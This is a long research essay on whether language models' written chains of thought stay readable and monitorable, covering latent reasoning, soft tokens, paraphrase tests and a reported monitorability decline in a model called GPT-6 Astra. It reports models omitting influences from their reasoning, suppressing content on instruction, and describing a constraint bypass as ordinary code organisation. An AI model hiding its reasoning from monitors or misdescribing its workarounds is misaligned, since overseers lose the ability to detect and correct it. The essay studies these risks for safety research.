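The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, states that standard transformers cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without a chain of thought. The no-CoT results are compatible with this because the theorems about depth concern the number of dependent steps, and a task that is hard for people may have few of them. The results do weaken the assumption that a model must write out reasoning to do a hard task.

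Many tasks don't require written reasoning. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* analysed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. It found that written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, models did almost as well without it unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

Models' ability to solve mathematics problems without a chain of thought has grown quickly. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Opus 4.5 got 51 per cent right with filler and no written reasoning, and 91 per cent when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Astra gets close to 90 per cent on competition mathematics with filler alone. A developer who used Opus 4.5 to judge which problems require a chain of thought would have been wrong about many of them within a year.

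Performance on Sudoku has changed much less. Solving a hard grid can mean trying a number, following its consequences from square to square, and starting again if they lead to a contradiction. When Astra answers immediately, it still gets more than two thirds of the puzzles wrong.

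## Which problems a narrow channel slows down

Anyone solving a hard Sudoku has to keep track of which digits are still possible in each empty square. With 50 empty squares and nine digits, that makes 450 yes-or-no entries, or up to 450 bits. Gemma 3 1B can write at most 18 bits per token, so it would need at least 25 tokens to write down all 450. The list also changes with almost every move.

The narrow channel slows down tasks like this, in which the working state is too large to write down in a few tokens at each step. The working state is whatever the next step needs from the earlier ones. If the state takes up $S$ bits and a token carries at most $b$ bits, passing it on as text takes at least $S/b$ tokens, and each token requires a forward pass.

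### Searching a network

Suppose a network has 1,000 places with one-way roads between them, and the question is whether a traveller can get from one place to another. A simple method is to find all the places one road away from the start, then all those two roads away, and so on. After each round, the solver needs a record of which places it has reached, which takes up to 1,000 bits, one for each place. If it has reached 500 places, listing their names in ordinary prose might take 1,500 tokens.

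If every place had one road out, the solver would need to remember only its current place. The route could be just as long, but each step would need about 10 bits from the previous step, as in the treasure hunt.

| Task | Working state | Bits | Gemma tokens needed at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling five cups | The current order | 6.9 | 1 |
| Following the only road out of each place | The current place | 10 | 1 |
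| Searching all roads among 1,000 places | The set of places reached | up to 1,000 | 56 |
| Tracking a lost walker among 1,000 places | The probability of each place, to 8 bits | 8,000 | 445 |

The search requires less writing than the table suggests, because a model can still read its earlier text. After each round it needs to write only the new places, so a complete search might list each place once, for about 1,000 entries. This doesn't work for the walker, because every probability may change at every step.

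### Ten vectors or thousands of tokens

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved how few steps the search could take if a model passed on vectors instead of tokens. In their version of the task, the prompt lists the roads, a starting place and two possible destinations, and the model has to pick the only one the traveller can reach. It reasons in continuous thoughts, feeding its top hidden state back in at each step instead of writing a token.

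They constructed a two-layer transformer that always answers correctly after $D$ continuous thoughts, where $D$ is the network's diameter, the most roads that any shortest route needs. The best method they knew of for a fixed-depth transformer that writes tokens takes a number of steps proportional to $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of places. For 1,000 places and a diameter of 10, that is ten thoughts compared with roughly a million tokens.

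The saving comes from putting the whole set of places into one vector. After $c$ steps, the thought is

$$h_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v,$$

where $V_c$ is the set of places within $c$ roads of the start and $u_v$ is the embedding of place $v$. Researchers call such a sum a superposition.

The first layer collects the start and end of each road at one position. In the second layer, attention compares the current thought with the start of every road and brings in the ends of all the matching roads at once. The feed-forward part then removes weak entries and gives the remaining places equal weight. To answer, the model checks which of the two destinations has more weight in the sum.

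The proof assumes that the embeddings are at right angles to one another, so the vector must have at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has entries. The construction sets aside three spaces of that size, or more than 3,000 numbers for 1,000 places. Gemma's vectors have 1,152 numbers for a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. Zhu and colleagues suggest that nearly perpendicular directions would save space in practice.

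The $n^2$ figure is the number of tokens one method uses, so the theorem also does not show that text needs a million tokens. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a shorter chain would be enough. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) describes a written search whose length grows with the number of roads times the logarithm of the number of places. With 3,000 roads, that is on the order of 30,000 tokens. Small transformers trained to write such searches got perfect accuracy on loop-free networks of 5 to 35 places.

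Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, proved a minimum number of written tokens under stricter rules. Wherever the text is cut, the model may produce the next token using only a fixed number of bits carried across the cut and a fixed number of tokens looked up from before it. Under these rules, the number of tokens needed to search a network grows at least in proportion to the number of roads, while following a chain of $k$ links takes only $k$ tokens, however large the network is. This matches the difference between a large working state and a small one. It doesn't prove that vectors beat text, because the transformer of Zhu and colleagues looks up any number of roads at once, which these rules don't allow.

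Small trained models behave much as the theorem suggests. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch to use continuous thoughts on networks where the answer was three or four links away. It was nearly always right. With written tokens instead, the same model was right about 75 per cent of the time and a 12-layer model 83 per cent, where guessing would get 50. Training showed the model only the best route, yet its continuous thoughts also contained other places it could have gone.

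In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) compared models of about 15 million parameters on a similar task and found that the width of the vector mattered more than the number of layers. Accuracy was 96 per cent with two layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, but 72 per cent with 12 layers and hidden states of 320 numbers. We would expect this if the main difficulty is fitting a large set into one vector.

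### Do models run out of room?

The theorem concerns a task chosen to suit vectors. Whether the channel holds models back on ordinary problems is harder to establish.

Some intermediate results are hard to put into words. A chess player may feel that a position is slightly uncomfortable without being able to say why. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) argues that a single token can't easily express certain abstract concepts, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the real advantage of vectors may be the freedom to use intermediate steps that match no word. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes Albert Einstein, who reported that he thought in signs and images and that words seemed to play no role.

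A model can use several tokens to express one idea, though. The forum post *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* proposes having a small decoder turn each output vector into several tokens, or even whole sentences, which the model would read back in. This would widen the channel while keeping it in language. One commenter worried that groups of tokens would develop into a private code. The poster replied that the decoder would write ordinary text in the ordinary order.

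The more common objection is that models don't use the capacity they already have. In Qwen3-8B's reasoning, four out of five tokens carried less than one bit. A commenter on the forum post found in a simple test that chains of thought had lower entropy than other model outputs, and concluded that models could easily convey more information per token but don't. Another commenter thought that if bandwidth were a pressing problem, reinforcement learning would have produced something like a multilingual *Finnegans Wake* instead of repeated stock phrases.

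A predictable token can still give the first layer of the next pass a finished result that that layer could not have computed itself, so low entropy is weaker evidence against a wider channel than it seems. Models also learn from fluent human text, so they may write sparsely because a denser code is hard to learn, even if a wider channel could help.

Limiting how much a model can write is a better test. Tomlinson and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 networks of 5 to 101 places, with up to three times as many roads as places. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell towards the level of guessing as the networks grew. With reasoning, it was almost always right, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to network size.

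They then turned off the hidden reasoning and told the model to reason in its answer within a word limit. Limits of 50 and 100 words were too tight for the larger networks, but 200 words were enough for near-perfect accuracy even with 101 places. So the model needed to write more for larger problems, but it normally wrote far more than it needed. For networks of this size, shorter writing would save a lot of time without changing the channel.

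### Feeding back mixtures of tokens

A more direct experiment is to widen the channel of an existing model and see whether it does better. The simplest way is to skip sampling and feed back an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_i p_i \, E[i].$$

If the model gave "40" a probability of 60 per cent and "45" a probability of 40 per cent, the next input would be a blend of the two, called a soft token. It keeps the uncertainty that sampling would discard, and in principle a model could follow both possibilities at once.

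Wu, Lu and colleagues tried this on three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025). The table gives average percentage scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Sampled tokens | Always the likeliest token | Soft tokens | Soft tokens with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
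| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Plain soft tokens did worse than sampled ones on all three models. To find out why, Wu and colleagues examined nearly a million steps of QwQ-32B's reasoning. The model's predictions after a soft token were almost the same as after the most likely token in the mixture alone, and usually very different from those after the second most likely. When they fixed the mixture at 60 to 40, both possibilities were present in the first two or three layers, but the one with the larger share dominated after that.

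Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's mixtures had an average entropy of about 0.26 bits, so there was often little to mix. When more than one token did have substantial weight, the choice was often between prepositions or punctuation marks, such as two kinds of bracket, and mixing those doesn't amount to exploring different lines of reasoning.

*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) showed the effect with colours. Backour blended the embeddings of three words such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", giving half the weight to the first and a quarter to each of the others, and asked the model what colour the result was. The average answer was 99.5 per cent red, when a faithful one would have been 50 per cent.

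Training makes this worse. A score of 1 means that a model preserves a mixture exactly, and 0 means that it switches abruptly at the halfway point. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13, while untrained copies of the same network averaged 0.61. The smallest model in the family scored 0.63 after training, against 0.82 for its untrained copies.

Even a network that preserved mixtures perfectly would lose them by feeding its probabilities back. Let $w$ be the weight on the first of two options, and let $u = 2w - 1$, so that $u$ is 0 for an even mixture and 1 or −1 for a pure one. If nothing else favours either option, Backour's equation is

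$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{L\,u_t}{2}\right),$$

where $L$ measures how differently the two options rank what should come next. When $L$ is above 2, the larger option grows. With $L = 4$, a mixture of 55 to 45 becomes about 98 to 2 in six steps. When $L$ is below 2, every mixture drifts towards 50 to 50, so the model forgets which option it preferred. In the two models Backour measured, $L$ was mostly above 2.

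The best reply is that these models may fail with mixtures only because they were trained to read one definite token at a time. Models trained from scratch on continuous thoughts do keep track of several places at once. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) attributes this, in a simplified two-layer model, to a limit on how strongly training makes the model favour its local matches. That limit stops the model from committing to one branch.

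Soft tokens can also help existing models a little. When Wu and colleagues added random noise to the mixtures, all three models scored higher than with sampled tokens, by about a point at most. They had tried several noise settings and kept one that worked well, which may explain some of the gain. But the noise also restored the chance to leave the most obvious path, which sampling provides and plain mixtures lack.

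In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics. During training, the models reasoned in soft tokens, which here were mixtures of ordinary tokens with added noise. With one attempt per problem, they did about as well as models trained on ordinary tokens. With 32 attempts, they solved more problems on average, so their reasoning was more varied. They did best when they wrote ordinary tokens after training, so the wider channel helped them learn but they didn't need it to reason.

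### Rounding away errors

Choosing one token can also remove small errors. Suppose an error in the network lowers the probability of "40" slightly, from 97 to 95 per cent. If the model picks the most likely token, it still writes "40", and the next pass starts from the same embedding as it would have without the error. Feeding a vector back directly would carry the error into the next pass.

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, worked out how such errors build up. If each step adds random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of $d$ numbers, and multiplies the size of any existing error by $\lambda$, the expected squared error after $M$ steps is

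$$\frac{1 - \lambda^{2M}}{1 - \lambda^2} \, d\sigma^2 .$$

With $\lambda = 1.1$, the typical error after 50 steps is about 256 times that of a single step. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it levels off at about 2.3 times. Errors therefore ruin a long chain only if the network tends to amplify them.

Zou and colleagues also proved that such noise leaves a written chain unchanged, but their proof covers only noise too weak to change any choice of token. Stronger noise can turn "40" into "41". Rounding then makes things worse, because the text shows "41" with no sign that the model was unsure.

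Tests on simple tasks show both effects. On grade-school arithmetic, Zou and colleagues cite scores of 42.9 per cent for written reasoning and 34.1 per cent for Coconut, a model trained to feed its hidden states back as input. On a network-search task, Coconut scored 97.0 per cent and written reasoning 77.5 per cent, though Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that models trained this way hardly used their continuous thoughts on that task. Outside language, *Discrete JEPA* (2025) reports that a system using discrete symbols predicted a pattern of colours perfectly for 200 steps, while versions using continuous values got steadily worse.

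A model can also combine written tokens with latent reasoning. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, trained small models to write only the most informative fifth or so of the tokens in each reasoning step and to feed hidden states back in place of the rest. With chains of similar length, average accuracy was higher than that of the best fully latent methods, by 9.6 per cent in relative terms on GPT-2 and 5.1 per cent on Llama-3.2-1B. Writing the most informative tokens worked better than writing random ones.

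Soft-token methods have also shifted toward discrete tokens. *CoTS* (2026), for example, always gives the sampled token at least half the weight in the mixture, to stop the reasoning from drifting.

None of this requires the tokens to be words. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) uses discrete codes that reduce the build-up of errors, but people need a separate decoder to read them. A network might also learn to round internally. The construction of Zhu and colleagues already does this by removing weak entries and evening out the rest, and it writes no tokens until the answer. If rounding is the only benefit of text, developers could get it without readable reasoning.

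### Notes that a model can correct

Another advantage of text as a working medium is that a model can revise it. A model could also look back at continuous thoughts, since they stay available to attention, but language models learn to read and edit text throughout their training.

A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* described how training might exploit this. After a wrong answer, the model would reread its chain of thought, find the mistake, insert a remark such as "let's list some other possibilities", and continue from the edited text. Developers would train it on the new chain if the result was better. Ordinary reinforcement learning only makes a whole chain more or less likely, while this method would show the model where it went wrong.

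The essay's author agreed that this was a good argument for text, but expected that models reasoning in vectors could eventually learn to examine their own reasoning too. Examining it in any depth might be much harder for them than rereading notes.

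## Why the written reasoning can be read, and what weakens this

People can follow a model's written intermediate results only if they know what the symbols mean. The token bottleneck limits the model to one vocabulary entry per step, but it doesn't determine what that entry stands for. "40" could mean forty minutes or "try the other method". It usually means forty because developers train models on human text before training them to reason.

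### Where the meanings come from

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote. Someone who writes "9:40 plus one hour is 10:40" goes on to treat "40" as a number of minutes. A model that processed "40" as something else would predict the following words badly, and training would correct the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the result a natural-language prior, in a passage that Redwood Research quotes. They expect a model's tokens to mean roughly what they mean to people, as long as training directly optimised the text to imitate human writing or to look good to human readers, and other training incentives were fairly weak. Incentives that push directly against ordinary meanings do more damage than unrelated ones.

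Neither condition depends on how many bits a token carries. If the argument is right, a narrow channel could be unreadable and a wide one readable, and examples of both exist.

### Six bits that nobody can read

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, gave existing language models 64 new tokens that had no meaning. In their method, called abstract chain of thought, the model reasons in these tokens and then answers in ordinary text. Each new token carries at most six bits, about a third of the ceiling for an ordinary token. They allowed at most 128 of these tokens per problem, so a chain could carry no more than 768 bits.

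The new abstract tokens started with random embeddings, so the model had to learn a use for them. In the first stage of training, each example contained a problem, a solution in words, a sequence of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract tokens could attend to the written solution but the answer could not, so anything useful in the solution had to reach the answer through the abstract tokens. The researchers then removed the solution and trained the model to produce the abstract tokens from the problem alone. After three rounds of this, they used reinforcement learning to make the chains that led to good answers more likely.

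The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The token counts include the answer.

| Method | Right (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, reasoning in words | 82.4 | 1,205 |
| Trained further to reason in words | 92.6 | 1,671 |
| Trained further to reason in abstract tokens | 90.8 | 144 |
| Identical pause tokens before the answer | 78.6 | 142 |

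The abstract chain came within two points of the best written one and was much shorter. On the 2025 AIME the scores were also close, at 24.4 and 25.6 per cent, but this is weaker evidence because the model used 3,438 tokens per problem and at most 128 of them could be abstract, so it could still reason at length in words in its answer.

In a separate test, shuffling the abstract tokens cut the MATH-500 score from 90.6 to 82.8 per cent, so their order matters. Their frequencies also came to follow a power law, as word frequencies do in human languages. But nobody has worked out what the individual tokens mean. The cache may also carry part of the reasoning.

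Redwood Research therefore makes no allowance for how little information an abstract token carries when it measures opaque serial depth. It counts a chain of 128 abstract tokens as 128 times as deep as a single forward pass.

### Many words at once

Text diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream, which refine a whole passage over many rounds, are the opposite case. Each round passes on only ordinary tokens and perhaps some blanks, but a passage of 500 tokens from a vocabulary the size of Gemma's can carry up to 9,000 bits.

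| What the next step receives | Bits, at most | Did the symbols get their meanings from human text? |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary Gemma token | 18 | Yes |
| One abstract token | 6 | No |
| A 500-token passage from text diffusion | 9,000 | Yes |
| One Gemma hidden state | 18,432 (nominal) | No |

Redwood Research counts the diffusion passages as readable points under its rule, but suspects they would be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought. The model works on the whole passage at once, so the intermediate versions may look garbled, and heavy reinforcement learning could make this worse. Google's DiffusionGemma passes continuous hidden values from round to round alongside the text, so it doesn't qualify under that rule. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that they can often work out what those values encode. Redwood Research doubts that decoding them can fully replace a readable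 chain of thought, particularly in larger models.

Writing in English words does not guarantee that the reasoning can be read, either. A natural-language autoencoder turns a hidden state into text and then back into a hidden state. Suppose a developer placed one between every two steps of a model and trained it to reconstruct the hidden state as accurately as possible. With long enough passages, the system would work just like one that feeds its hidden states back directly. The transcript might look like English, but training would have shaped its words to store numbers, and the words' ordinary meanings might have little to do with those numbers.

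### How training can shift the meanings

Reinforcement learning on final answers does not directly reward a model for using words in their ordinary sense. It reinforces every token in a successful chain of reasoning, whether or not a reader could tell what the token contributed. Suppose a model writes "wait" before rechecking its arithmetic, and the rechecking improves its answers. Over many rounds of training, "wait" could become a general trigger for checking and appear where a reader sees no reason for it.

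This drift is probably slow. Sampling a token is a discrete choice, so the training signal can't pass back through it to adjust the token numerically. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen text that the model already sometimes writes, so, as Redwood Research points out, the search stays mostly within a distribution derived from pretraining. Continuous thoughts lack this protection. Training can adjust each vector towards whatever is most useful for the next step, and nothing pushes it towards a meaning that people would recognise.

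The narrow channel may itself push models towards less readable text, because every token requires a forward pass and some developers penalise long chains in training. Pressure for short chains removes redundancy, which is much of what makes prose easy to check. Four out of five tokens in Qwen3-8B's reasoning carried less than one bit, so a model could write much more densely. The solution to the train problem could shrink to "9:40+1h=10:40, +25=11:05" without losing anything. A model might shorten it further by dropping the units, mixing languages or inventing abbreviations. Ramji and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as evidence that a model can improve while its chains of thought mix languages.

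The bottleneck that makes a model write out its reasoning also creates pressure during training to make the writing terse. A wider channel would ease that pressure, but latent feedback, one way to widen it, would replace the text.

The human text behind the prior may also become a smaller share of training data. Developers often train new models on the chains of thought of older ones. If those chains are hard to follow, the new model can learn to write the same way without any pressure from reinforcement learning.

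Redwood Research advises caution about fixing unclear chains of thought by penalising them during training, because training on the chain of thought can make it less informative. A penalty on suspicious reasoning, for example, may teach a model to leave the reasoning out of its text while still acting on it.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a different approach, which rewards a chain for carrying information about the model's own output. It uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose chains had become less useful to monitors, in one case because training had compressed them. Monitorability improved in all three, which suggests that at least some of the damage from terse writing is reversible.

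### Paraphrase tests

A model might write a sensible chain of reasoning but rely instead on some other feature of the text, such as its choice of "so" or "therefore".

A paraphrase test checks whether the reasoning depends on a signal hidden in the wording. The tester stops the model partway through its reasoning, paraphrases the text so far, and lets the model continue from the new version. For example, "9:40 plus an hour is 10:40" might become "an hour after 9:40, it is 10:40", which keeps the time but loses any signal hidden in the choice of phrase. If the plain meaning carries the reasoning, the model should do about as well as before. If its score drops towards what it gets without any written reasoning, the exact wording mattered.

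The test needs problems that the model can't solve without writing, because on any others it could ignore the text and still pass. A model can also fail the test without having used a code. The paraphrase may have lost a number, or it may be much shorter and leave fewer positions for the kind of unwritten work that filler tokens make possible. Some codes would also survive paraphrasing. For example, a model could store information in its choice of which example to work through first, and a faithful paraphrase would keep that choice.

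Abstract tokens have no synonyms, so nobody can paraphrase them. The shuffling test of Ramji and colleagues is the nearest equivalent to a paraphrase test, and they also ran it on written reasoning. Shuffling the steps cut the score of the best written version from 92.6 to 81.6 per cent. This shows that the model uses the order of its steps, but it doesn't test whether another wording would have done as well.

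### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues based their trust in a chain of thought on a model's need to write out its reasoning for some tasks and on its tendency to do so even when it doesn't need to. The need is the more secure of the two grounds, and Emmons and colleagues made this distinction central in 2025. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), Emmons and colleagues argued that monitoring had failed earlier on tasks the models could do without a chain, where the text could be a justification for an answer the model had already reached. When the chain was necessary, they found that monitors performed perfectly or nearly so.

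Bürger and colleagues agree that necessity matters but object that "necessary" is too broad a term. A model may need the chain for one part of a task while another factor influences the answer without appearing in the text. In their example, a model making a medical diagnosis has to convert laboratory values into familiar units. It may need to write down the conversion, but it can then take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass.

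They tested this by adding or removing one attribute of a case and sampling many chains. Let $p_1$ be how often the model gives a certain answer with the attribute present, and $p_0$ how often without it. The attribute must then have influenced at least a fraction

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the answers given with it present. If a diagnosis appears in 50 per cent of runs when the record gives the patient's sex and 40 per cent when it doesn't, sex influenced at least a fifth of those diagnoses. A monitor that relies on the chain needs at least a fifth of the chains to mention it.

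To make sure the chain was necessary, the researchers kept only cases in which the model gave the answer less than 1 per cent of the time when it had to reply immediately. On a hard diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute at least 24 per cent. The chains almost never mentioned either influence. The method gives rates over many chains and can't identify which answers were affected. It also assumes that an influence of this size is important enough for a good chain to mention.

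These failures are consistent with the argument from serial depth, since leaning towards a diagnosis because of a patient's sex takes hardly any dependent steps. Bürger and colleagues suspect that Emmons and colleagues got better results because their tasks needed many consecutive passes devoted to what the monitor was looking for. They expect chains to be monitorable again in such cases, unless training or the model's control over its text interferes.

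Whether the written reasoning exposes a model's harmful plan therefore depends on how much reasoning the harmful part needs. If the model can make the harmful decision in one forward pass, the chain of thought may reveal nothing about it, even when the rest of the task can't be done without the chain.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its previous models. In its standard tests, OpenAI gives a model a task and then asks a second model, the monitor, about what happened, for example whether a hint influenced the answer or whether the model cheated in its code. OpenAI scores the monitor on both the cases it catches and those it correctly clears, and varies whether the monitor sees the chain of thought, the actions or everything.

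Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths, and monitors given everything also generally did worse. Monitors given only the actions did better on Astra, although OpenAI attributes part of that gain to quirks of the tests rather than to clearer behaviour.

Most of the drop came from shorter chains. Astra often left out or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed, and its chain was more often empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared long chains of similar length, most of the gap closed, except in two of the tests. On one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the chain gave reasons that seemed independent of the change, much as in the diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied. Astra's wording was also sometimes milder. In some impossible coding tasks, Sol wrote openly about bypassing a constraint,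 while Astra tended to describe the same workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate.

Astra also had far more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.5 or Sol. OpenAI measures this by asking models to follow instructions about how they reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Long chains are harder to control, so it is fairest to compare chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Sol complied 48 per cent of the time and Astra 93 per cent.

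A model's chain of thought can include things the model doesn't need to write down. OpenAI asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them not to think about the question in their chains of thought. GPT-5.5 and Sol wrote the answer, William Clark, there anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Recalling a single fact takes no written steps, so the earlier models had written the answer only out of habit.

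AISI separately found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than either earlier model's and contained more unclear phrases, but that people could generally understand it. Some of these phrases would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. AISI also found early signs that the text becomes harder to read in the later turns of a long task.

Long calculations still showed up in the text. OpenAI gave Astra software tasks and asked it to solve a mathematics problem at the same time without being noticed. Each problem takes Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor with access to the whole record always detected this work. The monitor was looking specifically for unrelated mathematics, which made detection easier than it would be in ordinary use. Still, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside text about something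 else.

Astra still has to write tokens to do its longest reasoning, so observers can still read that reasoning. But fewer tasks now require writing, as its results without a chain of thought also indicate. On the other tasks, observers depend on Astra's habit of writing out its reasoning even when it doesn't have to, and that habit has become easier to change.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

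Days before the release, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than that competitors would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

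Kahn describes a looped transformer as producing no natural language except its final answer. That can't be true of Astra, since OpenAI's system card includes excerpts from Astra's chains of thought.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to this report by saying that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

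In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't account for the difference in Astra's control over its chain of thought, and fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain by grading it. It does not rule out architecture as a cause of Astra's greater ability to work without writing. That ability matters because OpenAI attributes most of the fall in monitorability to short chains and a reduced need to put reasoning into words. OpenAI also reports that control over the chain and the ability to work without one have risen together, so the two may share a cause.

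Training is a plausible part of the explanation. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models lose control over their chains of thought with more training after pretraining. But Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why when it published the card.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives several reasons for the general decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text they train on from the text they try to leave alone. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without words.

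Redwood Research says the cause of Astra's decline is unclear, but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor. Comparing Astra with a version of the same model trained without looping would settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) went further than the system card. It reported that "some architectural changes" and lower perplexity, which means better text prediction, improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

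The finding about perplexity may matter most in the long run, because better prediction is the purpose of pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that improvements in perplexity consistently go with gains in unwritten reasoning, and that looping can add to those gains. If that holds, models would need to write less with each generation, even if their developer kept the token bottleneck, avoided looping and never graded a chain of thought.

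AISI reached a similar conclusion about the trend in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), summarises one of the tests, in which researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, without such instructions.

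## What happens when hidden states are fed back

Researchers can now test premise 5, the claim that returning hidden states to the lower layers would let a model reason at length without writing, because several groups have built language models that return them. These models are small by current standards, with at most a few billion parameters, but they give some idea of how much the change improves performance and how much of the reasoning no longer appears in the text.

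### Replacing the token or adding to it

Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, is an early design published by researchers at Meta in 2024. While it reasons, the model feeds its top hidden state straight back into the first layer instead of writing tokens. It returns to ordinary tokens for the answer. On simple tasks, it did better than written reasoning on a network search but worse on grade-school arithmetic.

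Early results may fade over later reasoning steps. In *Why limit the Residual Stream to Layers and not Tokens?*, Farhan, Chaudary and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, and measured an 87 per cent loss of information by the sixth step. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, Coconut answered 10.4 per cent correctly, compared with 11.0 per cent for written reasoning. Adding a memory that carries facts from step to step raised Coconut's score by 3.6 points. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

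The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, feeds its hidden state back along with the token it produces at each step. Because it still produces tokens, developers can train it on ordinary text. The model has 24 layers, hidden states of 1,536 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens. A token therefore carries at most 16.6 bits, while the hidden state takes up a nominal 24,576 bits.

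Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the newly sampled token and $h_{t-1}$ the top hidden state that produced it. The input to the first layer is then

$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t).$$

$W^H$ and $W^G$ are tables of learned weights, $\sigma$ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the numbers, and the token determines how much of each one reaches the first layer. If the first entry of $W^H h_{t-1}$ is 2.0 and the token scales it by 0.3, the first layer receives 0.6.

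Wang and colleagues chose this form because they feared that a model could learn to ignore the hidden state if they added it to the embedding. In a smaller test, however, addition worked about as well, and the model still used the hidden state.

Generation then runs in a loop:

1. The model processes the prompt in the usual way and keeps the top hidden state at the last position.
2. It samples a token from that state.
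3. It combines the token's embedding with the state.
4. It runs the result through all 24 layers, which gives a new top hidden state, and goes back to step 2.

The hidden state already exists when the model samples the token, so feeding it back adds only two matrix multiplications per token. On a single Nvidia H100 chip, generation speed fell from 214 to 209 tokens per second. Feeding the state back also lets every layer use what the top layer computed at earlier positions, which the cache alone does not allow.

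### Why feedback is hard to train

Transformers train quickly because they process all the positions of a text at once, and feedback makes that impossible. The input at position 500 includes the top hidden state from position 499, which depends on the one from position 498. Computing these states exactly for a training text of 8,192 tokens would take 8,192 successive runs through the network instead of one.

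Wang and colleagues approximate the chain with a few parallel passes over the whole text. The first is an ordinary forward pass. In each later pass, every position receives its own token and the top hidden state that the previous pass computed for the position before it.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to pass 1 | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 |
| Input to pass 2 | token 1 | token 2 and the pass-1 state from position 1 | token 3 and the pass-1 state from position 2 |
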